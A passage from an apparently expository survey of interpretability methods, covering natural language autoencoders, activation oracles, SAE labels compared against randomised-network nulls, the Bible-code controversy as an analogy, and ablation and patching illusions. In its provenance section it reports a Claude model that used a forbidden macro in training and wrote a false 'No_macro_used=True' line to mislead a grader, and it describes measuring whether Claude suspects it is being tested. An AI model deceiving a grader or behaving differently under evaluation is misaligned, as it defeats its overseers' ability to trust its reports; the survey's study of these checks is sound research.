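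*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a score based on reconstruction could match an account to its own activation among 40 candidates 95% of the time. When the true account was compared with a fluent version in which one to four claims had been falsified, the score favored the true account only 56–64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Substituting an account of a different activation moved the reconstruction about 24 degrees further from the target, while substituting a falsified version moved it 0.06 degrees.

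Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, altered 1,517 specific claims in a released NLA's explanations, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Dingeto calls this a lower bound, because the test also misses content that the activation does contain. Paraphrasing an explanation did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstruction depended mostly on the explanation's general subject.

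Researchers have found different results on whether more training reduces false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their Claude models. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three smaller open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims that fitted the text fell from 21% to 7.6%.

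The explanations can still be useful. When Lek and colleagues gave another model only an explanation and asked it to pick the true continuation of the source text from ten candidates, it chose correctly at least 96% of the time. A claim that the text doesn't support might also be true of the model, which could have associations beyond what it has just read. But researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, and they have nothing similar for claims about what the model is thinking. A high error rate in claims about the text is therefore a good reason to be wary of claims about the model's thinking.

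### Descriptions that draw on the describer's own knowledge

A verbalizer can give a true description that doesn't come from the activation, because it is a language model with its own knowledge. It may also recover the input text from the activation and answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two older methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% with the better method, and also 64% when it read the question and the input text without any activations.

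They then trained a target model on facts about the invented tastes of invented people. A verbalizer that hadn't been trained on these facts answered every question about them wrong. In the reverse experiment, only the verbalizer was trained on the facts. A faithful description of the target's activations should have contained none of them, but the verbalizer gave the "right" answer between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the question and method. Lucky guesses may explain part of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but even the guesses had to draw on the verbalizer's own training, because the target had never been trained on the invented foods and sports.

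*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports a test that kept the nearby text constant. It used 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", from a model's work on maths problems. Each fragment appeared once with the complete problem and once with a version that lacked a necessary fact. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. In another test, the researchers asked the oracle why a model was about to change its mind. About 5% of its answers were correct, specific and impossible for another model to work out from the preceding text. When the researchers pushed a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle did detect the change before it showed in the model's writing.

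Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran the broadest test. They found odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to see what caused it. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Another model then had to predict which edits would change the behaviour. It did no better with an activation oracle, an NLA or labelled SAE latents than with the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues note that all three tools have helped uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, so the result may not apply to hidden goals.

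Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, offer the best evidence on the other side. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The activations apparently held information that the model couldn't report when asked directly. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so an auditor with a strong model may gain less from the descriptions.

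### How researchers check the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust themes more than details, and to give more weight to a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens. They found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. But neighbouring descriptions share a source, so a claim can also recur because the describer tends to produce it. When researchers asked the oracle in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it gave "10" and "12" for every problem, including one whose answer was −8,369.

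Asking the describer how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's stated confidence gave almost no information about whether its answer was right, at least for oracles whose activations the researchers had altered.

Training against false claims works better, up to a point. Bazzani and Mossing had a judge model reward true statements and penalise false ones during the last 50 training steps, which substantially improved accuracy. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Vague descriptions are hard to refute, and oracles already produce many of them. In one test in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, 49.4% of the answers were vague or generic. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to avoid both false and vague answers by training oracles on questions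 about what a model will write later in its reasoning, which can't be guessed from the nearby words.

The most convincing checks use evidence that the describer didn't write. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA explanations kept referring to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data. They searched the training files and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated foreign answers.

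They also used NLAs to ask whether Claude privately suspects that it is being tested. They counted a transcript as suspicious if any of 50 sampled explanations mentioned a test. Under this rule, a false mention in one explanation in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts. A few striking quotations would therefore prove little, so the researchers compared rates. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding transcripts and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and the rate tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. This is reasonable evidence that the measure tracks something about suspicion, but it doesn't show that any particular sentence in an explanation is true.

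### Keeping track of where a label came from

Machine-written descriptions already move from one document to the next. In a training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro that its instructions had forbidden and added a line reading "No_macro_used=True". NLA explanations described the line as a way to mislead a grader. Anthropic included the case in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated it in their paper and cited the system card, so readers can tell that both documents describe one observation. The transcript shows the macro and the false line, but the motive comes from the NLA explanations. If a later summary included only the claim that the model "tried to mislead its grader", readers would lose that distinction.

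Labels for latents can be separated from their evidence even more easily, because they are only a few words long. Suppose a model in an automatic pipeline reads a few dozen passages and labels a latent "references to coffee". A public database lists the label, and an auditing agent finds it there without seeing the passages. The agent reports that the model it is auditing was thinking about coffee, and a later paper cites both the database and the agent. The paper appears to have two sources, but both depend on the first model's reading of those passages.

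A record attached to the label would prevent most of this. It should include the person or model that wrote the label, the date, the prompt, and whether anyone has tested or edited the label since. It should also link to the raw passages, including those with weak activations, so that readers can look for ones that don't fit the label. For an NLA, the record should include the source text and the full explanation. The verbalizer's word choice is partly random, so a second run on the same activation gives a different paragraph. A researcher who quotes the best of ten runs should therefore publish the other nine.

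Researchers should show random examples beside the chosen ones, and pick the random ones by a rule they fixed before looking. Anyone adding up the evidence should then group it by origin and count each group once. Methods that agree may also share an origin. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE latents generally supported their NLA explanations. This is encouraging, but both methods start from the same activations, and similar language models may have written both the latent descriptions and the explanations.

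Each investigation by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues produces a written explanation of why a model behaved as it did, along with the measured results of every edit to the prompt. They describe the explanations as often compelling and probably wrong in places, and they use only the measurements to decide whether a prediction was correct.

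## Comparing a finding with what randomised systems yield

To interpret a label's score of 0.9, a researcher has to know what labels score on a network that has learned nothing. The clue hunters of 1969 needed the same kind of comparison, but apparently none of them searched a record on which nobody had hidden clues.

In LaBour's story McCartney died in November 1966, so any sign of his death on the Beatles' earlier albums had to be an accident. A group of friends could have spent as many evenings on *Rubber Soul*, released eleven months before the supposed death, as on *Sgt. Pepper*, playing it backwards and accepting the same kinds of flowers and hands as signs of death. If they had found about as many clues on both albums, the clues on *Sgt. Pepper* would have had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

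The comparison would have been flawed, because the *Rubber Soul* sleeve shows four faces and the *Sgt. Pepper* sleeve shows a crowd. Finding fewer clues on the plainer sleeve might only mean there was less to search. A good control resembles the real thing in everything except the property under dispute. In interpretability, this kind of control is a null model, which is a system that certainly lacks the claimed mechanism, such as a network with randomised weights.

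### The Bible code

In 1994 *Statistical Science* published a paper by Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg, who claimed that the Hebrew text of Genesis contained information about rabbis who lived millennia after it was written. They looked for equidistant letter sequences, which are words spelled by taking letters at a fixed interval, such as every third letter. For example, "Paul is dead" contains "USA" at an interval of three. They searched Genesis for the names of 32 famous rabbis and their dates of birth or death, and measured how close together each rabbi's names and dates lay. Then they shuffled the dates among the rabbis and measured again. On their best measure, only about four shuffles in a million did as well as the true pairing. After correcting for their use of four measures, they reported a significance level of 1 in 60,000.

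Michael Drosnin's best-seller *The Bible Code* popularised the claim that the Hebrew Bible contains encrypted predictions. He told *Newsweek* that he would believe his critics when they found the assassination of a prime minister encrypted in *Moby-Dick*. McKay (1997) replied in *Assassinations Foretold in Moby Dick!* with patterns from the novel about the deaths of Indira Gandhi, Martin Luther King, Leon Trotsky, Yitzhak Rabin and several others. Such patterns are harder to find in English than in Hebrew, because Hebrew leaves out most vowels and its letters form words more easily. Some readers thought McKay was claiming that the novel had predicted the murders, so he added a note explaining that the patterns were pure chance.

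The *Moby-Dick* example was enough to answer Drosnin, who had no fixed rules, but not Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg, who had a list of names, a measure of closeness and a statistical test. They had even run control tests on a Genesis-length passage from the start of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*.

In *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999) found the weakness in the 1994 paper's list of rabbis' names. Hebrew writers refer to a famous rabbi by many names, titles and acronyms, often with several spellings, and the 1994 paper used fewer than half of them. McKay and colleagues kept 83 of the names, removed 20 and added 29, and argued that each change was at least as defensible as similar choices in the original. With the new list, the same method gave a one-in-a-million result in *War and Peace* and nothing of interest in Genesis. A rabbi who inspected both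 lists called them "equally appalling", and a Bible scholar who studied them saw "no essential difference" between them.

The original control tests had missed this because they searched *War and Peace* with names chosen for a study of Genesis. If a list suits one text, for whatever reason, it will do no better than chance in another, and the first text will look special. A fair control repeats the whole search on the comparison text, including the choices about what to search for.

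McKay and colleagues also showed how much the result depended on small choices. Removing four of the 32 rabbis changed it from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30. The 1994 paper used three of at least eight possible Hebrew date forms. Each of those three gave a strong result on at least one of the team's two lists of rabbis, and none of the other five did. Witztum objected that his team's names followed rules that the critics had broken, but most of these rules first appeared in a letter written nine or ten years after the lists. The critics' new experiments on Genesis found no trace of a code. The critics didn't establish how the bias got into the original list, but they didn't have to, because the *War and Peace* result showed that the available freedom of choice was enough to produce the effect.

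### Training SAEs on random networks

An interpretability researcher can make a blank record by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on activations from each trained model and from three random versions of it:

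- the model as it stood before its first training step;
- the trained model with every weight replaced by noise, which had the same mean and variance as the weight matrix it replaced;
- the same, except that the model kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network.

Training changes the size of a network's weights, so comparing a trained network with its untrained original could pick up a difference in scale that has nothing to do with meaning. Matching the mean and variance is meant to prevent this, just as a clue hunter's control should be a sleeve with as much detail as *Sgt. Pepper*. On most measures, the versions with matched noise resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained original did.

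For each SAE, a language model wrote labels for 100 latents chosen at random. It then rated passages with marked tokens in the fuzzing test. Heap and colleagues measured the probability that it rated a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would give 0.5. For the largest network, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. The SAEs also reconstructed the random networks' activations about as well as the trained network's.

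Another control kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared, so the word "small" never entered the network in the same form twice. Label scores fell almost to chance. The labelling procedure therefore doesn't give high scores regardless of its input, and the random networks must have preserved something that this control destroyed, probably the identity of the words.

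The paper's examples support this. In one random network, a latent is active on "small", and its label mentions adjectives describing size. Another is active on "Christian", and its label mentions religion, though two of its three printed passages are about Hans Christian Andersen. A third is active on "trainers", whether the word refers to tennis coaches or Asics shoes. Someone who found the "Christian" latent in a trained model might well have added it to a list of religious features.

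Some simple algebra shows why random weights can leave this kind of structure intact. Suppose that an activation is a sum of a few directions, as an SAE assumes:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Multiplying it by any matrix W, random or not, gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + … + zₘ(Wdₘ)

The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same, and most of them are still zero. Real layers also contain steps that aren't simple multiplication. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that a random two-layer network preserved sparse structure despite such steps, and could even make featureless noise look sparser than it was. What an SAE finds may therefore come partly from the text and partly from the architecture. The researchers leave open which matters more.

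### What the averages hide

One reply to this experiment, which Heap and colleagues make themselves, is that the latents in random networks are real. A random network carries the identity of each word forward, so an SAE that detects "small" has described it correctly. These latents describe the network accurately, but training did not produce them. The same "small" latent in a trained model would therefore be weak evidence that training had taught the model anything about size.

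Another reply is that an average over 100 latents can hide the latents that training produced. To look for a difference, the researchers measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token *t* in its top passages, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that is active only on "small" has an entropy of 0. A latent whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. A latent that responds to "coffee", "espresso" and their equivalents in other languages has a higher entropy than one that responds only to "coff".

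In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random networks it was generally lower and showed no such rise. High entropy alone is not enough evidence of learning, since latents from the control with changing embeddings also had it, and no label fitted them. Some latents in trained models had both high entropy and a label that predicted them well, whereas in random networks labels generally fitted less well as a latent's activity spread over more tokens. High entropy together with a well-fitting label is therefore better evidence of learning than either measure alone. Heap and colleagues warn, though, that entropy doesn't directly measure how abstract a latent is, and a latent active on eight spellings of one surname would also score 3.

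Earlier studies had also distinguished trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite 2023 work by Bricken and colleagues, in which label scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer networks. The results conflict less than they seem to, because random versions of the smallest Pythia models also scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

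The chess result suggests which concepts random networks will do well on. Heap and colleagues point out that many concepts in language are rare, and that this sparseness goes along with meaning. Often a single word identifies the concept. A knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, is a relation between several pieces and needn't be rare. Deception is somewhere in between. A random network can easily yield latents for "lie", "fraud" and "fake", so these words make poor test material for a "deception" label. Passages in which someone lies but nobody uses these words would separate the trained model from the random ones much better, if the trained model has learned the concept.

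The experiment covers one family of models, one collection of text and one labelling model, and even the largest Pythia is small by current standards. The trend with size is discouraging for anyone who relies on label scores, but extending it to today's largest models would be a guess. The label scores also stayed about the same when the researchers trained deliberately crude SAEs on a Pythia model with a billion parameters, although reconstruction got clearly worse. These SAEs had a dictionary only twice as large as the list of activations and four latents active at a time.

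### Freezing the dictionary

Korznikov's team instead kept the language model, Gemma-2-2B, fully trained and froze parts of the SAE at random values. They were testing how much the SAE's scores depend on the directions and activation patterns it learns.

The directions dⱼ make up the SAE's decoder. In the frozen-decoder version, they are random and training changes only the encoder. In the frozen-encoder version, random weights determine which inputs each latent responds to, and training adjusts only its threshold and the decoder. The soft-frozen version lets the directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

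In the main comparison reported by Korznikov and colleagues, random baselines score about as well as fully trained SAEs, which looks bad for SAEs. The baselines score 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 on interpretability (a label's accuracy on the detection test), 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing.

Sparse probing finds the single latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive product reviews, from other text, and measures how accurately that latent classifies them. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. In causal editing, an experimenter tries to change one fact without changing others. For example, they replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often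 the other facts stay the same.

The headline figures come from different baselines. No single one matched the trained SAE on every test:

| SAE version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

These are averages over three runs for one SAE design, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents active per token.

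The probing result is the most damaging. A dictionary of entirely random directions, with an encoder trained to use them, closed most of the gap between 0.50 and the trained SAE's 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary's size, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance.

An edit that did nothing would presumably get an editing score of about 0.5, because it would fail to make the intended change but leave everything else alone. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better than that, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is much better. In layer 19 of the same model, the trained SAE scored only 0.51, and the frozen versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The near-tie probably means that neither kind could edit much there.

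The soft-frozen version matched the trained SAE at editing, but its dictionary is far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, and the closest of 73,728 random directions to any given target would usually have a similarity of only about 0.09. Every soft-frozen latent can therefore move much closer to a real feature than a random direction would usually be.

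Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a randomly placed feature has practically no chance of lying within a similarity of 0.8 of any starting direction, but a latent with a similarity of 0.6 to a feature could still be very useful. When they raised the required similarity to the starting direction to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31 to a feature, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. With the directions frozen, it fell to between 0.55 and 0.56. Letting the directions move even slightly seems to restore most of the ability to edit.

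"Match" is also a strong word for the overall results. Across 30 comparisons covering two models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With only three runs on each side, the tests may have missed some small but real differences in the rest. These results suggest that training the dictionary usually helps, but often by less than one would expect from a method meant to find the model's own features.

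The experiment doesn't suggest that the language model lacks those features. Its weights were trained throughout, so its activations already group related words and ideas. Among the paper's soft-frozen and frozen-encoder latents, one is labelled as time expressions for future events and deadlines, and another as words for kindness. The model may well have learned both groupings. Random directions in BERT seemed meaningful to annotators for much the same reason.

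Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than a judgment of SAEs themselves. They suggest that anyone proposing a new design should train the three frozen versions alongside it and report the gap on each measure separately. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics processor, so most research groups could do this.

### A test that counts random networks

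Saying that two sets of scores are "close" leaves room for argument. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test that puts a number on the comparison. A researcher applies a method to the trained network and records a result, such as a classifier's accuracy. The researcher then applies the same method to *B* randomised networks and counts how many do at least as well:

p = (1 + number of null results at least as good) / (B + 1)

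The 1 in the numerator stands for the trained network. If it were no different from the random ones, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 networks, so it would come first with probability 1 / (B + 1). With 20 random networks, p = 1/21, or 0.048, if none does as well as the trained network. If one does, p = 2/21, or 0.095, and the result is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

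The test is valid with any number of random networks, but that number limits how small the p-value can be. The limit becomes a problem when a researcher tests latents one at a time. Getting below the Bonferroni threshold for 73,728 latents would require nearly 1.5 million random networks.

A better way is to search the trained network's dictionary for the best "deception" latent, repeat the search for each random network, and compare the best latents. Twenty random networks are then enough, because each had the same number of chances to produce a lucky match. The critics of the Bible code followed the same principle when they chose new names for *War and Peace*. To keep the comparison fair, the person or program doing the search shouldn't be told which network is the trained one.

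*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three kinds of information, using 100 random networks for each. Each case uses a linear probe, a simple model that learns to predict a property from a weighted sum of activations.

The sentiment experiment used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The researchers averaged BERT's activations over each sentence and trained a probe on each layer to tell positive sentences from negative ones. On every layer of the trained network, the probe did far better than guessing but not significantly better than on the random networks. The trained network's advantage over the random ones grew in later layers.

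BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result. A random network still gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different activations, and averaging the activations keeps a rough record of which words a sentence contains. The probe can then learn from the labelled reviews which words go with praise. Much of the knowledge about sentiment is in the probe, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

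The next experiment trained probes on 500 sentences to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. The trained network looked impressive next to a baseline that always names the most common category, but only its middle layers were significantly better than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin. The paper cautions that the other layers do contain this information. Because "table" is usually a noun, a probe can usually label it correctly in any network that keeps words distinct, including a random one.

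In the last experiment, the researchers tested whether Pythia-160M represents where places are. They averaged its activations over the tokens in each place name and trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from the averages. Probes on the embeddings alone, before the first layer, explained about 45% of the variation in location, some 100 standard deviations better than guessing. The random networks in this experiment kept the trained embeddings but had random weights in every layer above them, and by the last layer their figure had dropped to about 38%. The fully trained network improved slightly on the embeddings, and in its final layers it was about 25 standard deviations above the random networks.

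The geography in the embeddings comes from training. A researcher who compared the model only with guessing would have credited the layers with it. But a probe's failure to beat these random networks would not show that the model had learned no geography, because the comparison subtracts whatever the embeddings had learned.

### What beating each null rules out

Every null model removes some things and keeps others. A finding that beats it can't be due only to what the null kept.

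| Null model | What it keeps | What it rules out if the finding beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled concept labels | The trained network and the text | A lucky or overfitted match between activations and concept |
| New random embedding at each appearance of a token | The trained weights | A score that the labelling procedure would give to anything |
| All weights random | The architecture, and which words appear where | A pattern that comes only from the text or the architecture |
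| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the embeddings learned | Information that the embeddings already supplied |
| Random rotation of the activations | All distances and angles between activations | A pattern that any direction would show as well as a neuron |
| Frozen SAE dictionary | The trained model, and the parts of the SAE that still learn | A score that an SAE could get without learning its full dictionary |

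A null can also be useless for a particular question. Rotating the activations changes every individual neuron but leaves an ordinary linear probe exactly as accurate as before, because the probe can rotate its weights to compensate. The probe therefore can't beat this null, whether or not the feature it found is real. Beating a null made by shuffling the labels doesn't show that a network has learned sentiment. A sentiment probe on a random network would easily beat it too, because the words in a review predict whether the review is positive.

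Some findings need a null built specially for them, such as the frequency-matched control latents in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*. A researcher who suspects that a "deception" latent merely responds to legal vocabulary could compare it with other latents that respond to legal vocabulary. A random network would be too weak a test, because a trained model differs from it in thousands of ways, most of them unrelated to deception.

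Suppose the "deception" latent beats the best latent from each of 20 fully random networks on passages where people lie without using the usual words. This would be good evidence about the latent's origin (p = 0.048). Adding a frozen-dictionary comparison would show whether the SAE's learned directions were needed to find it. If a frozen dictionary yields an equally good latent, the model may still have learned to represent deception, but the researcher has less reason to think the model uses this particular direction.

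None of these comparisons can show that the model uses the latent. A random network produces gibberish whether or not anyone interferes with its activations. Heap and colleagues had this problem with a standard SAE test, which replaces a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much its predictions get worse. They could interpret the result only for the trained models, because the random models' predictions were already poor.

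## Testing whether the model uses the feature

To find out whether a trained model relies on a latent, a researcher has to change the latent and see what happens to the output. Showing that a pattern is present doesn't show that it has an effect, which is why Vokey and Read tested separately whether reversed messages exist and whether they affect listeners.

Some of a network's activity can't affect its output. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 3,072 neurons in each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP multiplies their activations by a matrix that produces only 768 numbers, so the matrix cancels at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 independent directions. If the activations for two prompts differ only along one of these directions, a probe on the neurons could tell the prompts apart perfectly, but the rest of the model would receive the same numbers from the MLP for both. Makelov,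 Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call such directions causally disconnected.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes a latent's contribution. The researcher replaces the activation x with

x − zⱼdⱼ

then runs the rest of the model as usual and measures how much the probabilities of the next tokens change. If a latent represents deception and the model uses it, ablating it should change the predictions in stories where someone lies, for instance by making the model less likely to predict that the victim believes the lie. It should leave recipes alone. If nothing changes in the stories, or if the recipes change just as much, the result counts against the label.

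Labels usually come from a latent's activations, but how strongly a latent activates is a poor guide to what ablating it will do. Ronge and colleagues point to Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which a quick estimate of each latent's influence on the output predicted the effect of ablation much better than activation strength did.

Steering pushes the model along a latent's direction:

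x + cdⱼ

The number c sets the steering strength, which is often far above anything in ordinary text. The researcher then reads what the model writes. The label loses support if the text doesn't move towards the label's subject, or if a random direction of the same length moves it just as far. The causal-editing scores of frozen SAEs come from this kind of comparison. Successful steering shows that a direction can influence the output, but not that it does so at the strengths found in ordinary text.

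Activation patching copies a value from one run of the model into another. Given "The Colosseum is in", a model should answer "Rome". The researcher runs it on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores the activation of one component, and inserts this into the run about the Colosseum. If the answer changes to "Paris", the component probably carries information about where the landmark is. Patching can also copy a single direction v, of length 1, from prompt A into prompt B:

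x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B)v

Here v·x is the amount of v in the activation x, and everything at right angles to v stays as it was in B.

A patch is only as specific as the difference between its two prompts. To test a "deception" latent, a researcher could use two stories that match except that in one of them the speaker knows a statement is false. If the researcher copies the latent's value from that story into the other and the model still treats the honest speaker as honest, the result counts against the label. If the stories also differ in tone or length, a successful patch might have copied information about those differences instead.

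### When two pathways do the same job

Ablation can miss a component that the model does use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through the smallest example. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal units copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A OR B

Suppose either of two units, A and B, can produce the right output on its own. A researcher who sets only one of them to 0 at a time will still get the right output and conclude that neither matters, although setting both to 0 fixes the output at 0.

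Researchers often test a circuit, the part of a network they think produces a behaviour, by ablating everything outside it and checking that the behaviour survives. A circuit containing only A passes this test perfectly, because with B set to 0 the output is A, which equals X. A circuit containing only B also passes, as does one containing both. Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates the pair, which is the correct description of this network, and leaves a tie between A and B. They play identical roles, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

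Setting A directly, regardless of the input, separates the candidates:

| Intervention | Input X | Actual output | Prediction if only A matters | Prediction if only B matters | Prediction if both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who has run only the usual test should report that either pathway is sufficient. In this example it's obvious which unit to set, but in a large network a second pathway may operate only in certain contexts. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, finding interventions that reveal such a pathway is an open problem.

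Real models contain backup components. In a 2023 experiment by McGrath and colleagues, cited by Makelov and colleagues, removing one component of a large language model caused later, normally inactive components to compensate. SAEs also create redundancy by splitting one concept across several latents. So if ablating a "deception" latent changes nothing, the researcher should ablate it together with similar latents before concluding that the model doesn't use them.

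### A patch that switches on a dormant pathway

Patching can make the opposite mistake and produce an effect by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x and three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output equals the input, which reaches it only through h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, so h₁ is disconnected. It does depend on h₂, but h₂ is always 0, so h₂ is called dormant.

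Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5. Patching h₃ would have given the same output. The patch activates h₂ with the difference in h₁ between the two inputs, although neither unit contributes to the output when the network runs normally.

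Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small. The model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how it does this. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, signal in layers 7 and 8 whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups and contributes little.

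The team used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the intended way. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared. A result of 100% means no preference remained on average, and a higher figure means the model preferred the wrong name. They searched the MLP in layer 8 and the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to and later layers take as input.

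| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

(No part of the residual stream is completely disconnected, so there they removed the part that the three main name-choosing heads don't read.)

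Patching all of the MLP's activations made the model slightly more confident of the correct name. If those activations carried the signal, patching them all should have had a similar effect to patching the right direction. The 46.7% comes from sentences with names, objects and templates that the search had not used, so testing on new data didn't expose the problem. The team also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

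They saw the same pattern with facts. A patch along one direction could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole MLP. This helps explain why Hase and colleagues had earlier found that editing a layer's weights could change a fact even when the layer didn't seem to store it. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a model stores a fact.

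Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the directions as facts about how the network represents information. They argue that even a correct direction can have a large disconnected part, because activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore. When they remove the disconnected part of h₃, the true direction in the toy network, the patch gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the true direction would look illusory by this test.

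However, their calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than before. Rescaled to length 1, as in an ordinary patch, it gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes. But what remains of the misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled, because the network has only one output and only one direction leads to it. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works. Their general point still holds, and a large disconnected part is a reason for suspicion but not proof.

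Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with around 85% in their own work. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components often share a task, so a patch to one component matters if it removes half of the model's preference, even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

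Neither argument accounts for the −8%, which is the most important figure for a claim that the model uses the feature. Makelov and colleagues consider one alternative, in which the MLP contains two signals about the names that normally cancel and the patch changes only one of them. They think this is unlikely, partly because the effect doesn't depend on the MLP's weights. Their analysis also predicts such a direction in almost any MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part.

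They recommend searching at bottlenecks, especially in the residual stream, and checking a direction's role with evidence beyond its effect on the final output. They ran such checks on the direction in the residual stream. The heads in layers 7 and 8 write to it, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the name-choosing heads are most sensitive to. Two random directions there would typically have a similarity of about 0.03.

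### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

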